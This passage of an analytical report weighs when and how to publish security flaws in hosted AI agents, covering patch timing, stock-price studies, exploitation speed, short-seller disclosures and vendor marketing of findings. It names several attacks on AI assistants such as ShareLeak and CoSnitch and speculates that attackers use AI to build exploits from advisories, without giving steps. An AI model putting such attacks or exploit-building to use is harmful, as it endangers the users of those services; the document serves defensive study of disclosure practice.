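Arora and colleagues' estimate is a better guide to the effect of publication than a simpler comparison that appears to contradict it. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software research, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and the public ones lasted longer than those that only the vendor knew about. But finders may have been more willing to publish minor flaws, which vendors would have left until later anyway. Arora and colleagues tried to separate the effect of publication from the kind of flaw that people chose to publish, though they couldn't assign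 flaws to publication at random.

The estimate concerns flaws that became public before the patch, but Capsule published ShareLeak 90 days after the fix, too late to hurry Microsoft. Any pressure on Microsoft came earlier, from knowing that Capsule would eventually publish, and that is weaker pressure than a fixed deadline. Microsoft took at least 230 days to fix CoSnitch and, according to The Next Web, from August 2025 to January 2026 to fix Reprompt, Varonis' earlier attack on Copilot Personal. Among the flaws published at launch, pressure on the vendor is most plausible for PipeLeak, because Salesforce gave its fuller account of a fix only around the time the story came out.

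Investors also put pressure on vendors. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, ran an event study of roughly 150 announcements between 1999 and 2004, comparing each vendor's share price around the announcement with the price predicted from the wider market's movement. Vendors lost about 0.6% of their value on average, or $0.86 billion, per announcement. They lost more when the flaw was severe or when they had no patch ready.

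Dividing the dollar figure by the percentage gives an average company value of about $143 billion, so a few very large companies must account for much of the dollar loss. The percentage is more useful, but it is not a reliable guide to how far a share price would fall today. The announcements in the study often concerned products central to the vendor's business, whereas a flaw in Copilot Studio affects a small part of Microsoft's business. Investors have also seen thousands of flaws since the study.

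All of this research predates AI agents and covers software that customers installed and patched themselves. No comparable study exists for hosted agents. Vendors probably still dislike news coverage of an unfixed flaw, but the size of the effect could be quite different when a vendor can change its own service in an afternoon, or when it can say that the agent behaved as intended and needs no patch.

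### What attackers get, and how quickly they use it

*Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) found that disclosure made vendors respond faster but also increased attacks. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Telang, Arora and Nandkumar, 2006) used records of attacks on honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract intruders. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined after a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, but patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

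The jump probably happens partly because the patch reveals the flaw. Attackers can compare the old version of a program with the new one, see what changed, and go after customers who haven't updated. They can't do this with Copilot Studio, because they never have a copy of either version.

For installed software, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw has fallen to minus seven days, which means that attacks begin, on average, a week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These averages are easy to misread because they include only exploited flaws, and a few that attackers used long before anyone else noticed can pull the average below zero.

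*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) instead measures time to exploitation from the day each CVE record appeared. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws. The company identified 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 23% of the flaws had evidence of attacks on or before publication day, down from 29%.

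So the typical exploited flaw came under attack sooner, but fewer exploited flaws were under attack from the start. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of CVEs had grown sharply. The number of newly exploited flaws equaled 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the period. A finder who publishes a flaw can't assume that attackers will use it within days or that customers will have months to protect themselves.

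Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a relatively fast case of exploitation. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, and Google's analysts saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week. The analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare software versions, read advisories and turn published demonstrations into working attacks, because this is easier than finding new flaws. The speed of the BeyondTrust attacks doesn't prove that the attackers used AI this way.

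Garrity counted 28 newly exploited flaws in AI systems in the half-year. Intruders exploited two flaws in LangFlow, one of the agent-building tools in OX's report, and stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and tried to move on to other machines. CISA had not added either flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Many customers run LangFlow themselves, as they do LiteLLM, whose flaw CISA listed as exploited 54 days after OX published. Nobody has reported real attacks using ShareLeak, EchoLeak or SearchLeak, which were all flaws in hosted services.

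### Do AI agents make embargoes useless?

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. He argues that an embargo therefore protects an open-source project less than it used to, and that maintainers need to patch and release faster.

A small change to a project's code might reveal the vulnerability it repairs. Skilled people could always study such a change and guess what it fixed, but few had time to do this for thousands of projects. An agent can read every change as it appears. If a maintainer puts the repair in public code on Monday and ships a new version on Friday, attackers may have a four-day head start on everybody who installs the software.

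The argument is a good one against silent fixes in open code, such as Anthropic's change to the review tool that Guan attacked.

This argument has less force for a hosted agent, where the public sees no code change. Clues can still get out in other ways, as when Copilot's own output named the setting behind CoSnitch. None of this supports publishing before a fix. If attackers can now build an exploit from a hint, a full description on launch day helps them at least as much, and the better response is for the vendor to fix the flaw sooner.

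### Publishing before the fix, with it, or months later

Publishing before a fix exists puts the most pressure on vendors but also helps attackers the most. *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a pseudonymous researcher began posting exploits for open-source software on GitHub on 27 June and passed 30 within days, without telling any of the maintainers. One was for Flowise, the agent-building tool whose list of permitted commands OX had bypassed. The researcher had nothing to sell and wanted to attract people to the field, believing that write-ups of old, fixed flaws are dull.

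An analyst told Poireault that attackers were already using the worst of these flaws, which was in a widely used networking library. Another researcher had separately reported that flaw through VulnCheck, so the attackers may not have learned of it from the GitHub collection. Either way, the maintainers had to write a fix while the exploit was public.

Publishing an unfixed flaw is easier to defend after the vendor has refused to fix it. The Zero Day Initiative (2026), which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, told Microsoft on 5 February about a flaw in the handling of Office links that could expose login data. Microsoft replied on 4 March that the flaw didn't meet its bar for a security fix. The Zero Day Initiative gave notice on 13 April and published eight days later, 48 days after the refusal. Zenity waited almost four times as long to publish after Anthropic closed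 Zenity's reports on Claude in Chrome.

Publishing a vulnerability at the same time as its fix works best for hosted agents, because customers learn what happened while their logs still cover it. For installed software, waiting about 30 days after the fix is reasonable, so that customers can update first.

Once a flaw has been fixed on the vendor's servers, waiting for a product launch to publish it does not help customers. A finder who waits for months after such a fix needs another reason, such as retesting the fix with new wordings of the attack or giving a rival vendor time to fix the same flaw.

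Yet a finder can publish a prompt warning and still have a good launch. Capsule could have published a short warning in January and kept the name, the demonstration and the technical account for April, though the launch would have been a little less novel.

### When the finder bets on the share price

Money has distorted disclosure far more in two cases outside AI, in which somebody stood to profit from a fall in the vendor's shares.

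MedSec, a security startup, found flaws in pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and home monitors made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to Muddy Waters rather than to St. Jude. Muddy Waters is an investment firm that sells shares short, betting that their price will fall, and MedSec's pay depended partly on how well the bet against St. Jude did. Muddy Waters published the findings on 25 August 2016 without the technical details, and St. Jude's shares fell about 5% that day.

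St. Jude denied the claims and sued. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that part of the evidence was weak, because an improperly connected device could produce the same error messages. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later confirmed flaws in the home monitors, and St. Jude released a patch on 9 January 2017, 137 days after the report. In August 2017, the FDA approved new software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, which patients could get only by visiting a clinic. For months, patients knew that their implants might be vulnerable but could do almost nothing about it. The FDA advised them to keep using the monitors, because the medical benefits outweighed the risk.

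CTS Labs, an Israeli startup, gave the chipmaker AMD less than a day's notice before announcing 13 flaws in its processors and chipsets on 13 March 2018. CTS Labs warned on its website that it might have an economic interest in the companies it wrote about. Within hours, the short seller Viceroy Research published what it called AMD's obituary, arguing that the shares were worth nothing. Nobody has shown that CTS Labs itself bet against AMD.

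Trail of Bits, which CTS Labs paid to check the flaws, confirmed that the attacks worked, and AMD confirmed the flaws a week after the announcement. AMD also pointed out that an attacker needed administrator access to the machine first, and someone with that access can already do a great deal of harm. AMD promised updates within weeks, and its share price barely moved.

CTS Labs' technology chief, Ilia Luk-Zilberman, defended the short notice with an argument that had merit, though this was a poor case for making it. He wanted finders to tell the vendor and the public at the same time that flaws existed and what damage they could do, and to keep the technical details secret until a fix. Project Zero now does something similar when it names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. It tells the public less than Luk-Zilberman proposed, and it has no stake in the vendor's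 share price.

A short seller has worse incentives than a startup at launch. Telang and Wattal found that a vendor's shares fall further when there is no patch, so a short seller profits most by publishing before the vendor can act. A startup like Capsule does better if the vendor confirms and fixes the flaw, because its announcement can then include a CVE number. Short sellers and startups are both tempted to make the flaw sound as bad as possible. In the two older cases, the flaws were real, but the first descriptions overstated some of the evidence or the danger. A launch-day report deserves about the same trust, in that the flaw is probably real but may be exaggerated.

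### Other ways to sell with a flaw

Aurascape, which sells controls on companies' use of AI, followed a fairly normal disclosure process for a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode. The flaw gave Aurascape's researchers a command line on the temporary cloud machine where the agent works. The company told OpenAI on 4 August 2025, and OpenAI confirmed the flaw the same day. A fix followed within two weeks.

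Aurascape then added in its press release that its customers "were safeguarded even before the patch". It explained that it lets a company limit agent mode until the company's security team has vetted it. Switching a feature off protects people from its flaws, but that is different from detecting or blocking the attack. By Aurascape's own account, the flaw affected only one user's short-lived session and no customer data, so its customers hadn't been in much danger.

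Grego AI announced a bounty when it launched on 12 May 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI security startup Grego AI debuts, claims record $250,000 bounty* (2026), the company says its system found a flaw that could have let an attacker take $27.7 million from a blockchain protocol, and that the $250,000 reward is the largest ever for a flaw found entirely by AI. It didn't name the protocol, which protects the protocol's users because attackers learn nothing from the announcement. But outsiders can't confirm the flaw, the payment or how much of the work the AI did, whereas Capsule's announcement was much easier to check, though riskier for customers.

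In 2026, Echo sold private patches for flaws before their public disclosure. Its customers got protection earlier, while everyone else stayed exposed. These patches lose value once the flaw is public and the vendor's own fix is free, so a company that sells them gains from a long embargo. A company preparing a launch instead wants the embargo to end on launch day. Selling a patch also spreads knowledge of the flaw, because customers could study what it changes.

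AI developers now advertise their models by publicizing the flaws the models find in other people's software. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, warned that AI could help attackers find flaws, and published a list of findings in May. Garrity reports that Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings, and that by the time of his analysis 126 had led to published CVEs and attackers had exploited one. The list still had its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 had passed Anthropic's disclosure deadline.

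Those figures have since improved, but by November maintainers had patched only about 12% of the findings that Anthropic had reported to them. Repair is the slow step, and maintainers do most of it. Publishing a total like 23,019 reveals no method to attackers. But customers can't tell from it whether any of the flaws are in software they use, so it gives them no warning. They mainly learn that the model is good at finding flaws, before anyone has confirmed most of the findings.

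### Questions to ask about a launch-day claim

Most of what a reader needs to know about such an announcement comes down to five questions.

1. Has the vendor fixed the flaw? "Addressed" and "mitigated" can mean a new filter, a changed default or a sentence in the documentation. It helps to know whether the attacker has lost a capability, such as sending email to strangers, or only one wording of the attack. If customers have to install something or change a setting, the announcement should tell them what.

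2. Since when? The date of the fix shows whether "zero-day" still means anything and which logs to search. A reader should also look for the date of the report. If the finder gives neither date, the vendor's CVE record may not supply them.

3. Who scored it? The finder and the vendor have opposite interests here, and "critical" may not refer to a CVSS score at all. The separate choices behind a CVSS score are more informative than the total, especially whether the victim has to do anything.

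4. Does the product on sale stop this attack? The company may have built it before finding the flaw, or may only be able to switch the affected feature off. A claim to detect an attack is weaker than a claim to block it, since an email with the customer database may be gone before anyone reads the alert.

5. Who tested that, and how? The best answer is an outsider who was free to change the wording and who also counted how often the product blocked legitimate work. None of the launch announcements described here cites such a test.

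The number of attempts matters too. If a company runs its own attack ten times and its product blocks all ten, the product could still miss as many as 26% of such attempts, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a miss. Both figures are valid only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, and an attacker who has read the announcement will try something else.
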